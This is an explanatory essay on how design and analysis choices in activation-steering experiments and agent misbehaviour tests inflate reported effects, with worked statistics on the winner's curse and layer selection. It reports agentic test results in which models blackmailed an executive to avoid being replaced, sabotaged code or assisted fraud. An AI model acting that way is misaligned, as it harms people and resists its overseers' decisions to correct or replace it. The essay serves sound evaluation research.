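# Researcher degrees of freedom in activation steering and agent behaviour studies

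## Steering experiments, agent tests and the choices they leave open

A researcher degree of freedom is a choice in the design, analysis or reporting of a study that the researcher could defensibly have made differently. The term comes from psychology, but two kinds of experiment on large language models also leave many such choices open. In activation steering, researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal state while it runs. In agent tests, they put a model in a staged situation, with documents to read and tools to use, and count how often it does something harmful. People cite the resulting numbers as facts about a model, such as how much more sycophantic a vector makes it or how often it blackmails someone in a hundred runs. These numbers depend partly on the model and partly on the researchers' choices, and readers often have no way to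 tell how much each contributed.

### How a steering experiment works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each token position, the model holds a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back in. This running list is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model uses it to predict the next token. Steering changes the list partway through the stack but leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the remaining layers process the modified list, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes.

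To decide what to add, researchers usually collect two sets of text that differ in the behaviour of interest. They run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract:

v = mean(a⁺) − mean(a⁻)

Here a⁺ stands for the activations on text that shows the behaviour and a⁻ for those on text that shows its opposite. The result, v, is the steering vector. While the model generates its answer, the researchers add v to the residual stream h at the chosen layer, scaled by a number α, the multiplier:

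h ← h + αv

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then their difference, v, is (2, −1). With a multiplier of 2, adding v changes a state of (0, 5) to (4, 3). A negative multiplier shifts the state in the opposite direction.

An early form of activation steering took its vector from a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. Each pair is one multiple-choice question with two different answers. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One copy ends with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no", and the researchers recorded the activations at that letter. They then added the vector at every position after the user's prompt.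 In one example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 and a multiplier of 2, Llama 2 responded that this was a great idea. With a multiplier of −2, it declined to recommend the diet.

Researchers first run the test items on the unsteered model (α = 0), then run the same items with the vector added, and report the change. For multiple-choice questions, the usual measure is the share of items on which the model picks the answer that matches the behaviour. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, questions that offer a smaller reward now or a larger one later. The unsteered model made the short-sighted choice on 24% of the test questions, and steering at the best layer raised this to 98%. Other effects were tiny, such as a rise from 86% to 88% in sycophantic answers from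 Llama-3.1-8B. Free-text answers have no letter to check, so a second language model, called a judge model, has to score them. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) makes its before-and-after comparison cleaner by having the model always output its most probable next token. Any difference between two runs then comes from α alone, not from random sampling.

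### How an agent test works

An agent test normally varies the model's situation and leaves its internals unchanged. An agent here is a language model that can act through tools, for instance by reading and sending email. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a test in which 16 models each played "Alex", an agent overseeing email at a fictional company.

Each run starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before everything else, which gives Alex a role and a goal, such as serving American interests. Alex then receives some routine emails, along with one thread showing that an executive named Kyle will replace Alex that same day with a system that has opposite goals, and another showing that Kyle is having an affair. The model writes out its reasoning and next action, perhaps a message to Kyle, and the judge model checks this transcript for blackmail. Anthropic used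 Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, along with some fixed text-matching rules. Because models generate text partly at random, the researchers repeated the run 100 times and reported the behaviour rate, the share of transcripts judged to contain blackmail. It was 96% for Claude Opus 4.

A blackmail rate alone cannot show what caused the behaviour, so Anthropic also ran control versions with no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals. No model blackmailed anyone in these controls.

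The rates are now out of date, but the design has lasted. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 35 scenarios across seven industries. Each gives the agent simulated tools and an inbox with two or three easy tasks. While doing them, the agent comes across a threat to itself and an opportunity for misconduct, and no instruction points to either. GPT-5 mini scores every response against a rubric written for that scenario. Each model is run 25 times per scenario, for 875 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6's misconduct rate stayed near zero throughout, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four other failures in frontier agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

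### Degrees of freedom, p-hacking and forking paths

Nearly every step above involved a choice among alternatives. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". Examples include whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude and which conditions to compare. They looked through about 30 articles in one journal to see how psychologists handled suspiciously fast reaction times. Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, while others dropped anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the hoped-for result. Simmons and colleagues attributed the problem to ambiguity combined with the wish for a finding, and thought malice played little part.

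Steering studies involve similar choices. Large multipliers often turn a model's output into gibberish, which a judge may mistake for the target behaviour, for example by scoring nonsense as hallucination. Hundia and colleagues therefore kept only combinations of layer and multiplier for which more than 28 of 32 responses were fluent. Another team could have required 25 or 30. Such a choice biases a result only if the options lead to different answers and seeing those answers influences which option the researchers pick. The cut-off probably made little difference here, because they report that most combinations produced either very few broken responses or a large majority of them, though they did not formally test other cut-offs.

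*Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 researcher degrees of freedom, from vague hypotheses at the start of a study to unreported failed studies at the end. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty for AI agents, including several with no real counterpart in psychology, such as the model version, the tools available to the agent and the rule for retrying a failed response.

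Researchers can exploit this freedom on purpose, which is usually called p-hacking. The name comes from the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) define p-hacking broadly, as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. Researchers who report only rates can do something similar by changing the prompt or the layer until the rate looks impressive.

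A study can go wrong even when the researcher runs only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write y for the data, φ for the full set of analysis choices and T for the resulting test. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes T(y; φ). One who tries many analyses and reports the best computes T(y; φ_best(y)). Gelman and Loken think researchers mostly compute T(y; φ(y)), meaning that they run a single analysis but choose it after seeing the data, and would have chosen a different one if the data had been different.

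Gelman and Loken illustrate this with an invented study in which Democrats and Republicans take a short mathematics test, framed in terms of either health care or the military. The theory that context matters could explain the expected pattern appearing only among men, who might be more ideological, or only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs one sensible test and reports it honestly. But the guarantee behind a p-value, that only 5% of tests will give a false positive when there is no effect, depends on what the researcher would have done with every data set that might have turned up. Saying truthfully that "we only ran one analysis" therefore does not answer the objection. Gelman and Loken came to regret words like "fishing" because people who know they did not fish conclude that the problem does not apply to them.

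The same thing can easily happen with agents. Suppose a team steers a model in two scenarios. The behaviour changes clearly in the first, but in the second the model hardly ever misbehaves, steered or not. The team decides that the second scenario is too weak to be informative and reports only the first. If the results had been reversed, the team could have argued equally well for reporting only the second.

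Gelman and Loken also say the problem is small where real differences are large, samples are large and measurements are precise. Gemma's increase from 24% to 98% would still be clear even with considerable researcher flexibility. Llama's increase from 86% to 88% is a difference of one question on a 50-question test set.

### Cheap runs and few defaults

Vaccaro argues that the risk depends on the combination of how much time and money it takes to run another configuration and how many configurations are defensible. Experiments on people allow plenty of flexibility, but recruiting and paying participants is slow and expensive, which limits how much researchers can try. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but a fixed test set and a standard metric leave fewer choices. Experiments with AI agents are both cheap and flexible, since another configuration takes seconds and costs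 cents, and many of the choices, in Vaccaro's phrase, "lack principled defaults".

To show that the choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, under 2,430 specifications, each a complete combination of choices. The results ranged from reverse anchoring to effects stronger than those typical of humans. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between models and between questions, but a paper that reported only a small subset of the specifications could have reached almost any conclusion.

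Vaccaro's argument concerns behavioural experiments, but it seems to apply to steering too. Panickssery and colleagues could compute a vector in under five minutes on a single graphics processor, and trying another multiplier takes only another round of generation. Defaults vary too. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the common methods differ in how many contrast examples they use and in the layer and token position at which they read activations. As a partial safeguard, researchers typically choose the layer on a validation set kept separate from the final test data, according to *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026). They still have to choose the contrast, the metric and the judge, which this convention doesn't cover.

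Agent tests have no standard judge either. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its agent scenarios. The choice of judge can affect the results. In a validation check, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that an earlier judge had flagged one behaviour about twice as often as it should have.

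The economist John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt the value of preregistration (filing a public plan before collecting data) when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They have a point, since a sceptic can easily rerun such an experiment with other settings. Vaccaro replies that published code reproduces only the choices the team settled on, and that busy reviewers seldom explore others. This seems right about incentives, since a team has much more reason to try another setting before publishing than an outsider has afterwards. But the low cost also makes it feasible for a team to run and report every combination of settings.

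### An imagined study

Suppose a team wants to know whether steering can make an email agent safer. It builds a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, and adds it to an open model that plays an agent like Alex. The team uses the same grid as Hundia and colleagues, with layers 10 to 31 and multipliers of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10.

| Choice | Options | Specifications so far |
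|---|---|---|
| Layer | 22 | 22 |
| Multiplier | 5 | 110 |
| Scenario (blackmail, leaking documents, falsifying a report, disabling a monitor) | 4 | 440 |
| Judge model | 2 | 880 |
| Metric (share of harmful transcripts, or average severity from 1 to 10) | 2 | 1,760 |

All 1,760 specifications are defensible, and there would be more if the team also varied the contrast, the prompt wording and the token position at which it reads activations. Hundia and colleagues compared three such positions for free-text answers, and including all three here would raise the total to 5,280. The choices of judge and metric, in the last two rows of the table, require no new agent runs. At 100 runs per setting, the team generates 44,000 steered transcripts for the 440 combinations of the earlier rows, then rescores the same transcripts with the other judge and the other metric.

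The paper might then report only that steering at layer 17 with a multiplier of 3 cut the blackmail rate from 60% to 35%. The team may have fixed that setting before it began, tuned it on separate data, reached it through a few reasonable adjustments, or searched the whole grid and kept the best cell. The reported result would look the same in every case, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the team chose the setting. A rate near 50% from 100 runs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the true effect, an error known as the winner's curse.

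## How trying many settings inflates a reported effect

Suppose a steering vector has no effect on a model's behaviour, and a team tests it anyway. With the usual cut-off of p < 0.05, one test has a 5% chance of giving a false positive and a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. If the team runs k independent tests, the chance that all of them correctly show nothing is 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

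1 − 0.95^k

With a cut-off of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for 5 independent tests and 64% for 20, so a team that tries 20 useless settings will probably find one that seems to work. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests needs a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the tests are correlated. But the team has to count every test it ran, including early ones that are easy to forget.

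Many steering and agent studies report rates without any p-values. In those studies, the same luck inflates the size of the effect.

### The largest of many noisy estimates

Suppose a model answers 50 multiple-choice questions and, steered or not, has a 50% chance of picking the answer that matches the behaviour on each one. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a score of 43% or 57%.

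Now suppose the team tries two useless settings and reports the better one. For any two scores a and b,

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The better of two scores equals their average plus half the absolute difference between them. The first term averages 50%, which is the true value, and the second is never negative. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 10 points and an average absolute size of about 8, so reporting the better setting adds about 4 points on average, although each score on its own is unbiased. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses this identity to derive the bias for any two options that are truly equal.

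The maximum rises further as more settings are tried. The largest of 110 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The imagined study had 110 combinations of layer and multiplier, so even if none had any effect, the best would score about 34 out of 50 where the true average is 25, an apparent gain of about 18 percentage points.

| Settings tried | Chance of at least one false positive | Average maximum, in standard errors | Apparent gain, 50 items | Apparent gain, 500 items |
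|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 | 8 points | 3 points |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 | 13 points | 4 points |
| 110 | 99.6% | 2.5 | 18 points | 6 points |
| 1,760 | over 99.9% | 3.4 | 24 points | 8 points |

Inflation grows fastest over the first few settings tried. On a 50-item test, going from 1 setting to 5 adds 8 points, while going from 110 to 1,760 adds only 6. Even "a few reasonable adjustments" can therefore inflate a result more than the phrase suggests. Using more test items reduces the inflation, but halving it takes four times as many.

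The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize's value the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

*Painless Activation Steering* (2025) plots accuracy on validation data against steering strength. Each point shows the best result from 18 layers (8 to 25), so it probably overstates the accuracy that the same settings would achieve on new questions. The curve can still help a team choose a steering strength.

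Fixing a setting in advance reduces the number of combinations from which the best result can be picked. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists 14 hyperparameters (settings that the researcher chooses) in its steering pipeline. With only two options each, they would allow 16,384 combinations. The study varied two and fixed the other twelve, either at standard values from earlier work or for reasons of experimental design. The fixed values may be poor, but they were not chosen because they happened to score well on the test data.

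### Why real searches inflate less

The 18-point figure assumes that the 110 estimates are independent and that no setting has a real effect. Real sweeps usually violate both assumptions, and each violation makes the bias smaller.

The estimates are correlated partly because every setting answers the same 50 questions. If those questions happen to be ones that draw sycophantic answers, all 110 scores rise together. So does the unsteered score, which means that this part of the luck mostly cancels out of the reported gain. Neighbouring layers also tend to give similar results, because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream. *Decision System Engineering* gives the expected excess of the best of N options as

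√(V(1 − λ)) · m_N

Here V is the variance of each option's error, λ is the share of that variance common to all options, and m_N is the average maximum of N independent draws, in standard errors. The 18 points fall to 13 if λ is 0.5 and to 8 if it is 0.8. A team can estimate λ for its own sweep from the item-by-item scores.

A real difference between settings matters even more. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, give the bias for two treatments as a function of the true gap between them, Δ. Averaged over which treatment wins, their formula comes to

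bias = D · φ(Δ/D)

where D is the standard error of the difference between the two scores and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With 50 questions, D is about 10 points. The bias is 4 points if the settings tie, 2.4 if one is truly 10 points better, 0.5 at a gap of 20 and 0.04 at a gap of 30. A setting that is 30 points ahead wins almost every time, with or without luck.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) found the same pattern when they simulated two models on a 500-task benchmark. When the models' true success rates were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score exceeded its true success rate by 1.23 points on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true rates were 50% and 60%, the average excess was below 0.01 points.

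The amount of inflation depends on how far the best setting is ahead of the others, and that gap can be small even when the gain over the unsteered model is large. Suppose ten layers all truly raise a behaviour from 10% to 50%. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 61% on 50 questions. The reported gain is then 51 points instead of 40, which overstates the effect but still correctly shows that steering works.

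Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated this bias for the top entry on the public leaderboards of 14 AI benchmarks. Their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks, about the size of many steering test sets. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems, the estimate was only 0.9 points, but 7 of the 13 new records set there in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

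### What held-out data repairs

The usual safeguard is to tune the settings on one set of items and measure the effect on another. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that take both images and text, chose its layers and multipliers on development sets. It picked the layers with the largest effect averaged across models and datasets, and this averaging also makes the choice less noisy.

If the best of 110 useless settings scores 68% on the tuning questions, it will score 50% on average on new ones, because the extra 18 points came from chance. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues ranked models on a random half of each benchmark and rescored the winner on the other half. The winner's score fell by 2.38 points on average, and by nearly 8 on one benchmark with 25 tasks in each half.

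The new estimate is unbiased, but it is no more precise than any other estimate from the same number of items. Making it more precise requires further runs of only the winning setting and the unsteered model. Searching 110 settings on 50 questions takes 5,500 answers. Another 500 answers from the winning setting add 9% to that total and cut the standard error to about 2 points.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the problem in prompt tuning, which uses the same kind of search. They tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, kept a shortlist of six or ten candidates and scored these on a separate pool of more than 1,100 questions. When they picked the candidate that scored best on the pool and reported that same score, it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value.

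They acknowledge that not all of that gap is luck. Their reference value averages over the shortlist, and a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 10% more weight, so any rule that picks a single winner will tend to exceed it. Choosing the winner on half the pool and scoring it on the other half gives a fairer comparison. Choosing and scoring on the same data exceeded that result by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, but even a difference this small can change a conclusion. In one mathematics run with the model Yi-1.5, the default prompt scored 19.6% and the tuned winner 21.4%, but choosing and scoring on separate halves gave 19.8%.

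### What held-out data leaves alone

Held-out items guard against luck in the choice of items, but not against selective reporting of a setting that stays the same in both sets, such as the scenario. Suppose a steering vector truly reduces misconduct by 5, 10, 15 and 30 points in four scenarios, and the team reports only the last. More runs of that scenario will confirm the 30 points, even though the average across all four is 15.

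The choice of judge or metric works the same way. If a team tries two judge models and keeps the one that gives the larger effect, that judge will probably give a similarly large effect on new transcripts. The held-out result then accurately estimates the effect as measured by that judge, which may not be what readers want to know.

Held-out data also becomes less reliable when it is reused. Suppose a team tests its tuned setting, dislikes the result, adjusts the prompt and tests again on the same held-out questions. If it reports the best of five such attempts, it has in effect searched over five settings, which can bring back up to 8 points of inflation on a 50-item test. The team could leave this out of the paper and still truthfully report that it kept its tuning and test questions separate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues note that repeated queries to the same validation data can destroy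 statistical guarantees unless the procedure limits how much each answer reveals. One such procedure, the Ladder, was designed for machine-learning competitions and shows entrants a new score only if it clearly beats their previous best.

### When corrections help and when they overshoot

If fresh data are unavailable, a team can estimate the inflation and subtract it. One approach is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average of all the settings:

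adjusted effect = μ + b(observed effect − μ), with b = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average effect, τ is the spread of the true effects and s is the standard error. If μ is 0, τ is 5 points and s is 7, then b is about one third, and an observed gain of 18 points shrinks to 6. *SAGE* (2026), a study of automated prompt search, applied this method to its own cumulative gain of 29.4%, which it called "optimistically biased". The shrinkage was substantial because the measurement noise was larger than the spread of the true effects. The method depends on a good estimate of τ, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) warns that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to such prior assumptions.

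Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues use a bootstrap instead. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of tasks, rank the models on it and record how much the winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They rescale the average excess to the full number of tasks and use the result as the correction. They compared this method with others on 100 synthetic leaderboards, modelled on SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew each model's true score.

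| Correction | Remaining bias of the winner (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Bootstrap with smaller samples | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Repeated splitting removed almost all the bias but made the estimate more variable, so its total error was slightly larger than that of the smaller-sample bootstrap. Shrinkage did little, probably because the models differed so much in ability that the formula treated most of the winner's lead as real.

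The bootstrap subtracts too much when one setting is clearly best. In the simulation with success rates of 50% and 60%, the true bias was 0.008 points, but the bootstrap subtracted 0.18. With much smaller samples it subtracted 0.82, because small samples make a real gap look like a near tie.

Berman and colleagues also found that the best correction depends on the size of the difference, using simulated experiments with 20 to 100 participants split between two treatments. When the treatments were equal or nearly so, the least biased method was cross-fitting, which chooses on one half of the data and scores on the other, then swaps the halves and averages. Aggressive bootstraps pushed the estimate below the truth in the same cases. When the difference was large, roughly that between rates of 50% and 85%, leaving the winner's score uncorrected worked best. A team does not know in advance which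 case it is in and has only the same noisy scores to judge from.

The right correction also depends on whether the question is about the chosen setting or the best available one. Suppose the reported gain is 18 points, the chosen setting truly gives 8 and the best available setting gives 12. The report is 10 points too high for the chosen setting and 6 too high for the best one, and the team loses 4 points by not using the best one. Berman and colleagues call these quantities the selective winner's curse, the global winner's curse and regret, respectively. Correcting the reported number does not reduce regret, and splitting the data increases it because the team then chooses a setting using only half the data.

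Ordinary confidence intervals are also invalid after selection. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add controlled randomness to the choice of winner so that they can calculate valid intervals afterwards.

Most steering studies can get fresh questions easily enough that testing on them is preferable to using these corrections. The corrections also require the scores of every setting tried, so they can't be applied to a study that kept only the promising ones. The bootstrap of Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues treats the released answers and judge scores as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from generating new answers or running the judge again.

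## Choosing the layer and the multiplier

Most steering researchers choose a layer and a multiplier by running a sweep, in which they try many combinations, score each one and keep the best. They first have to decide which layers and multipliers to try, what counts as best, and which data to use for the choice and which for the reported result. "Best" might mean the largest effect, or the largest effect that leaves the model usable. These two definitions can lead to very different settings when the sweep includes high multipliers.

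### A sweep from start to finish

Hundia and colleagues tested every combination of 22 layers and five multipliers on three small open models (Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B) and five behaviours: sycophancy, survival instinct, short-sighted choices, hallucination and corrigibility. They covered only layers 10 to 31 because earlier studies had found that steering works less well outside the middle of a model. For each behaviour, they used 300 multiple-choice questions for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing.

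The researchers computed a separate vector at each layer from the training questions. They then steered with each vector at all five multipliers and scored each run by how often the model's answers to the validation questions matched the behaviour. They kept the highest-scoring multiplier at each layer, then chose the highest-scoring layer. They used the test questions only to report results. A full sweep takes 110 runs for one behaviour on one model, and the study needed 15 sweeps.

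Reporting the final score on separate test questions prevents the winner's curse from inflating it, but luck can still lead to a poor choice of setting. A score on 50 questions moves in steps of 2 percentage points, so several of the 110 settings will often tie or nearly tie.

### Why the two choices depend on each other

The same multiplier can have a large effect at one layer and almost none at another. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) steered a model to act less like an assistant and more like a human user. Developers test AI agents with simulated users, which tend to be too wordy and too patient. Jeong and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations as the user and as the assistant, and used the difference between the average activations as their vector. They tried multipliers of 0.1, 0.2 and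 0.3 across the layers. At each setting, the model wrote requests for 100 tasks, and a judge model rated how user-like they were from 1 to 5.

The unsteered model scored 1.51. Averaged over all layers, the scores with the three multipliers were 1.62, 1.78 and 2.01, so even the strongest multiplier added only half a point. At layers 11 to 13, however, steering added about 2 points, and at layer 11 the strongest multiplier raised the score to 3.76. A paper could truthfully report a gain of either 0.5 or 2.25 from this sweep.

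Differences in scale can cause part of such an interaction. Suppose a steering vector has length 10 and the multiplier is 2. The push then has length 20, which is large if the activations at that layer have length 50 and small if they have length 200. Jeong and colleagues avoided this problem by making the push proportional to the length of the activations:

h ← h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for length, so a multiplier of 0.3 always adds a vector 30% as long as the state it changes. Layers 11 to 13 still stood out, so scale did not fully explain the differences between layers. A team running its own sweep would do better to vary the layer and the multiplier together, because if it first compares layers at a weak multiplier, it could easily miss the few that would work at a stronger one.

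Jeong and colleagues stopped at 0.3 because stronger steering degraded the output, but even within that limit the best multiplier depended on what they measured. In simulated mathematics tutoring, the unsteered model expressed doubt in 39% of its messages and showed a misunderstanding in 4%, compared with 34% and 22% for real students. A multiplier of 0.3 raised the model's rates to 57% and 19%, so it matched real students better than no steering on misunderstandings but worse on doubt.

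### Fixing one layer for every behaviour

Researchers can avoid repeating the sweep if the same layer works for everything. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat. They swept every layer on validation data and found the best one "remarkably consistent" across many datasets. They then used layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen for every later experiment. These choices still depended on data, but a lucky result on one dataset has little influence when the same layer works best on dozens of others.

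They also avoided picking a single multiplier. For each question, they took the model's logit (its raw score for a possible next token) for the answer that matches the behaviour and subtracted the logit for the other answer. They measured this difference at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. They reported the slope, which they call steerability, as the effect. If the average difference is −2 at a multiplier of −1, 0.5 at 0 and 3 at 1, the steerability is 2.5.

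A slope uses every multiplier tried, so researchers cannot pick the best one to report, but they still choose the range. A straight line describes the response well only while the effect grows steadily, and a range wide enough to include multipliers that break the model would mix the effects of steering with those of the breakdown.

Although the best layer was consistent, steering was unreliable. Tan and colleagues found that its effect at the fixed layers varied widely from question to question, and on several datasets it had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. An average over a test set hides this, however carefully a team chose the layer.

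Hundia and colleagues are less confident that one layer will work across behaviours and models, and say the best layer often differs between them. Their own multiple-choice results partly support this. On Llama and Qwen, the best layers all fell between 11 and 18, except for sycophancy on Llama, where it was layer 20. A fixed layer in that range would usually be close to the best one, but the role-vector results suggest that being a few layers off can sometimes remove most of the effect.

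### Ranking layers before steering

Another option is to predict the best layer from the training data. Hundia and colleagues used the discriminability index, d′, which earlier researchers had used to predict which datasets would steer well. It measures how cleanly the two sets of training activations separate along the steering vector. To calculate it, they first place each activation a on a line through the averages of the two sets:

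κ(a) = 2(a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

Here v is the steering vector and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The scale is such that the average activation with the behaviour lies at +1 and the average with its opposite lies at −1. The index is the distance between these averages divided by the typical spread within each set:

d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½(var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)))

Since the averages are always 2 apart, a spread of 0.65 gives a d′ of about 3.1 and a spread of 0.2 gives a d′ of 10. In the multiple-choice data, the highest d′ at any layer was between 7.6 and 10 for short-sighted choices, depending on the model, but only 2.0 to 2.5 for sycophancy. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a d′ of 2 puts about 16% of each set on the wrong side of the midpoint, while a d′ of 10 leaves practically no overlap.

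Calculating d′ requires no steered runs, because it uses the activations already collected to build the vector. Reusing those examples probably makes the separation look better than it would on new ones, but this matters less when d′ is used only to rank layers.

Hundia and colleagues compared the full sweep with two shortcuts. The top-1 rule uses the layer with the highest d′ and tries all five multipliers there, which takes 5 runs instead of 110. The top-3 rule tries the three highest-ranked layers and keeps the one that scores best on the validation questions, which takes 15. They scored each shortcut by the share of the best layer's gain that it recovered on the test questions:

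share recovered = (selected − unsteered) / (best − unsteered)

For corrigibility in Gemma, the unsteered model scored 44%. Steering at the top-1 layer raised the score to 84%, and steering at the best layer raised it to 92%. The shortcut therefore recovered 40 of the 48 points gained at the best layer, or 83%. Across all the models and behaviours, the median recovery was also 83%, and the top-3 rule raised it to 97%. When the researchers repeated the comparison with vectors built from free text, the result depended on which position they read the activations from.

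| Where the activations come from | Median share recovered, top-1 | Median share recovered, top-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, at the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, averaged over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, just before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The top-1 layer was a bad choice in some cases, which the medians don't show. For hallucination in Llama, the unsteered model scored 36% on multiple choice, the top-1 layer 48% and the best layer 80%. For sycophancy in Llama, the top-1 layer scored 82%, below the unsteered model's 86%, while the best layer reached 88%.

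### What a fixed rule does to the freedom to choose

A team that commits to the top-1 rule before it sees any steered output has one layer to report instead of 22, so with five possible multipliers it chooses among 5 settings instead of 110. If no setting has a real effect and the team tunes and reports on the same 50 questions, this cuts the average apparent gain from 18 points to 8. Fixing the multiplier in advance too would remove it. However, the chosen setting may be worse than one a sweep would have found.

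The rule gives this protection only if the team keeps to it when the result is disappointing. Suppose a team applies it to sycophancy in Llama and finds that steering has lowered the score from 86% to 82%. The team could reasonably decide that the rule is unsuitable here because d′ was low, and run a full sweep instead. But it would probably have kept the rule if the score had been 88%, so the choice of method depends on the result, which is the problem of forking paths again. The team could avoid this by deciding beforehand when the rule applies, for instance by planning a full sweep whenever the highest d′ is below 3. It would also need to fix in advance the number of layers to try and the token position at which it reads the activations.

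### Criteria for the winning setting

When a sweep is necessary, picking the largest effect is risky because the strongest multipliers are also the most likely to break the model. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge could reduce sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They took the vectors from a published library and steered at the middle layer its creators had used, so they didn't have to choose a layer. They chose the multiplier from eight values on each model, four positive and four negative. The values were large because the researchers had scaled the vectors to length 1. They went up to 5,000 on Gemma but only 500 on Qwen, whose activations are much smaller.

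To keep tuning separate from testing, Kelkar and colleagues split 300 philosophy questions in half. On the tuning half, they picked the multiplier whose effect was furthest, in the expected direction, from that of random vectors at the same strength. They repeated this with five random seeds, kept the multiplier picked most often and measured its effect on the test questions with three other seeds. On average, steering toward three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen.

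Taking the most common of five picks makes the choice less dependent on one lucky split. However, the tuning and test questions were not fully separate, because 12–15% of the test questions under each seed were also used as tuning questions under another. Kelkar and colleagues did not measure how much this overlap affected the results. The effect was probably small, since most of the test questions were new and there were only eight multipliers to choose from.

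A more serious weakness is that their criterion ignored whether the output made sense. For the Pacifist role on Qwen, the procedure selected a multiplier of 500, at which the model repeated "the truth that is the truth" over and over. The researchers noticed this and left the result out of their main comparison. A fluency filter like the one Hundia and colleagues used for free text would probably have excluded that multiplier before the selection was made.

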